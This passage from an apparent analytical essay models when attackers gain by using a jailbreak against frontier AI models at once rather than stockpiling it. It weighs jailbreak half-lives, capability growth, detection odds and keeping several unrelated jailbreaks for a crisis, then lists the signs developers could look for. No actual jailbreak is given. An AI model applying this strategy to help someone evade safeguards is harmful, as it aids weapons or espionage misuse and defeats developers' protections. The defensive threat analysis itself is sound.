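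A jailbreak with a half-life of three months is worth holding for about six weeks if capability doubles every 89 days, but it is not worth holding at all if capability doubles every 196 days.

The trend appears fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would change the best wait by less than two weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

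But each doubling of the time horizon need not be worth the same to an attacker. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had horizons of under 4 minutes in early 2023 and over 5 hours by late 2025, so part of the growth METR measured came from that easier range.

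METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons vary greatly between fields, so its figures are a better guide for an attacker who wants help with hacking than for one who wants help with a biological weapon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecast horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October. If useful capability took 8.6 months to double, twice as long as assumed, an attacker whose jailbreak has a six-month half-life should not wait.

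The author also acknowledges that value may not grow by one unit each time capability doubles. If value stopped growing at twice today's level, nobody should wait longer than one doubling time. If value doubled whenever capability did, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months should wait forever, which shows that the formula can't be trusted far into the future.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports the assumption that an attacker would benefit from a stronger model's extra ability. But the jailbreak is useful only to the extent that the stronger model outperforms weakly protected rivals, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting to use it if that lead doesn't grow.

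### What the July model leaves out

The half-life matters most, and nobody has measured it for secret jailbreaks. If it matched RAND's five-year median lifetime for software exploits, which the essay mentions in a footnote, an attacker following the formula would wait seven years. 0DIN's results suggest a much shorter half-life. If one jailbreak in eight survives a change of model, and models change every 56 days, as OpenAI's did this summer, the half-life is about 19 days. Waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life exceeds three months, so a secret jailbreak would have to last about five times as long as those known ones.

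The attacker doesn't know the half-life either. If it were equally likely to be 3 months or 12, the best wait would be about 5 months and would earn only 15% more than immediate use. Waiting the full 13 months would earn 5% more than immediate use. Testing the jailbreak periodically would reveal when it stopped working, but every test passes through the developer's servers, where it might be detected.

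The smooth curve also does not show when the risk comes. Waiting benefits an attacker only once a better model is released, and new safeguards usually come with that model. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months from ordinary causes, and the new model's safeguards separately halve its chance of surviving. The 13-month wait is then worth 0.95 instead of 1.90, which is less than using the jailbreak immediately. Waiting that long is better than immediate use only if the jailbreak has at least a 53% chance of getting past the new safeguards.

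Another simplification is that the attacker uses the jailbreak only once. An attacker could instead use it sparingly today and keep it for later. With a half-life of 12 months, using it now earns 1, and if nobody notices, the attacker still has a jailbreak worth 1.90 on average. This beats leaving it untouched if the early use has more than a 47% chance of going unnoticed. A careful attacker who sends only a few dozen requests may well have better odds.

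The essay also leaves out the effort of finding a replacement jailbreak. An attacker who uses up a jailbreak today will need to find another when the better model arrives. One who waits 13 months has a 53% chance of needing a replacement anyway. Waiting gives up one unit of value today for a 47% chance of avoiding a search later, which makes sense only if avoiding the search is worth more than about 2.1 units. In tests described by Davies, specialists needed between ten minutes and seven hours to find a jailbreak, so for most models the search is too quick to justify waiting. Waiting could be worthwhile if a future model is so well defended that even a well-funded team might fail to find a jailbreak.

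*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that individual jailbreaks become less effective over time while the underlying weakness remains. A team that can find new jailbreaks therefore stays valuable longer than a collection of old ones.

The case for hoarding is strongest for software that splits a harmful task among several AI agents. The essay defines a jailbreak as any technique that extracts harmful work from a model, which includes this software. The software doesn't rely on one distinctive prompt, so it probably has a longer half-life, and it becomes more useful as the agents improve.

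### One answer or continued access

When an attacker is best off using a jailbreak also depends on how much help they need. Some need only one answer, such as the solution to a technical problem holding up a weapons project. A later patch can't take back an answer they have saved, so they have no reason to preserve the jailbreak. If a current model can give the answer, they gain nothing by waiting and risk losing the chance to get it.

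If no current model can give the answer an attacker wants, using the jailbreak immediately is worth nothing, and the best wait in the July formula becomes the jailbreak's full average life, h/ln 2. That is about 4.3 months for a half-life of three months and 17 months for a half-life of twelve. After that wait, the jailbreak has a 37% chance of still working, whatever its half-life. This attacker has the clearest reason to hold a jailbreak back, but also the least reason to have searched for one so early, because it would usually be better to wait for the capable model and search then. The exceptions are attackers who expect that model's safeguards to be much harder to beat or who cannot accept a delay.

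Other attackers need a model's help for weeks, for example to run an espionage campaign. A jailbreak gives them no lasting foothold, because every new harmful request has to get past the safeguards again. Stuxnet, by contrast, needed its exploits to get into the plant, and a patch released afterwards would not have removed it.

Long use also makes detection likely. If each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an investigation, an attacker has only a 14% chance of sending 2,000 requests without starting one. That is very low stealth in the 2014 model, so the attacker should save the jailbreak for a crisis if it would keep working while unused, and otherwise use it now.

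An attacker preparing for a crisis would need more than one jailbreak. If heavy use got each one blocked after ten days, a sixty-day operation would take six. If half the stored jailbreaks stopped working every six months, the attacker would have to store 24 to expect six to still work a year later, and would need a permanent team to replace the ones that stopped working. The jailbreaks would also have to be unrelated, because a classifier trained on one can block others that resemble it.

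### What each attacker should do, and how it would show

| Attacker | Best course | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal with steady opportunities | Use a jailbreak at once and replace it when it fails | Heavy use of a new technique until the developer blocks it, followed by a search for another |
| Someone who needs one answer that a current model can give | Ask now, in as few requests as possible | An isolated use in stored logs, found after somebody else reports the technique |
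| Someone who needs one answer that no current model can give | Search when a capable model arrives, or save a jailbreak if finding one then may be too hard | First use soon after a major release, with a technique that also works on older models |
| State that needs weeks of access in a crisis | Keep several unrelated jailbreaks and replenish them | Several unfamiliar techniques in quick succession, each appearing as the last one fails |

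Developers could already look for some of this evidence by testing each new technique they catch on the older models they still have. A technique that fails on all of them is probably recent. One that works on a model from a year ago might have been in somebody's stockpile, especially if it first appeared in traffic just after a big release or at the start of an international crisis.

That test could not prove hoarding, because an attacker may have only just found a weakness that has existed for years. A sudden rise in strong attacks after a release could also come from skilled newcomers for whom models had just become useful, rather than from hoarding. Only the attackers' own records of when they found and first used each jailbreak could distinguish these explanations.
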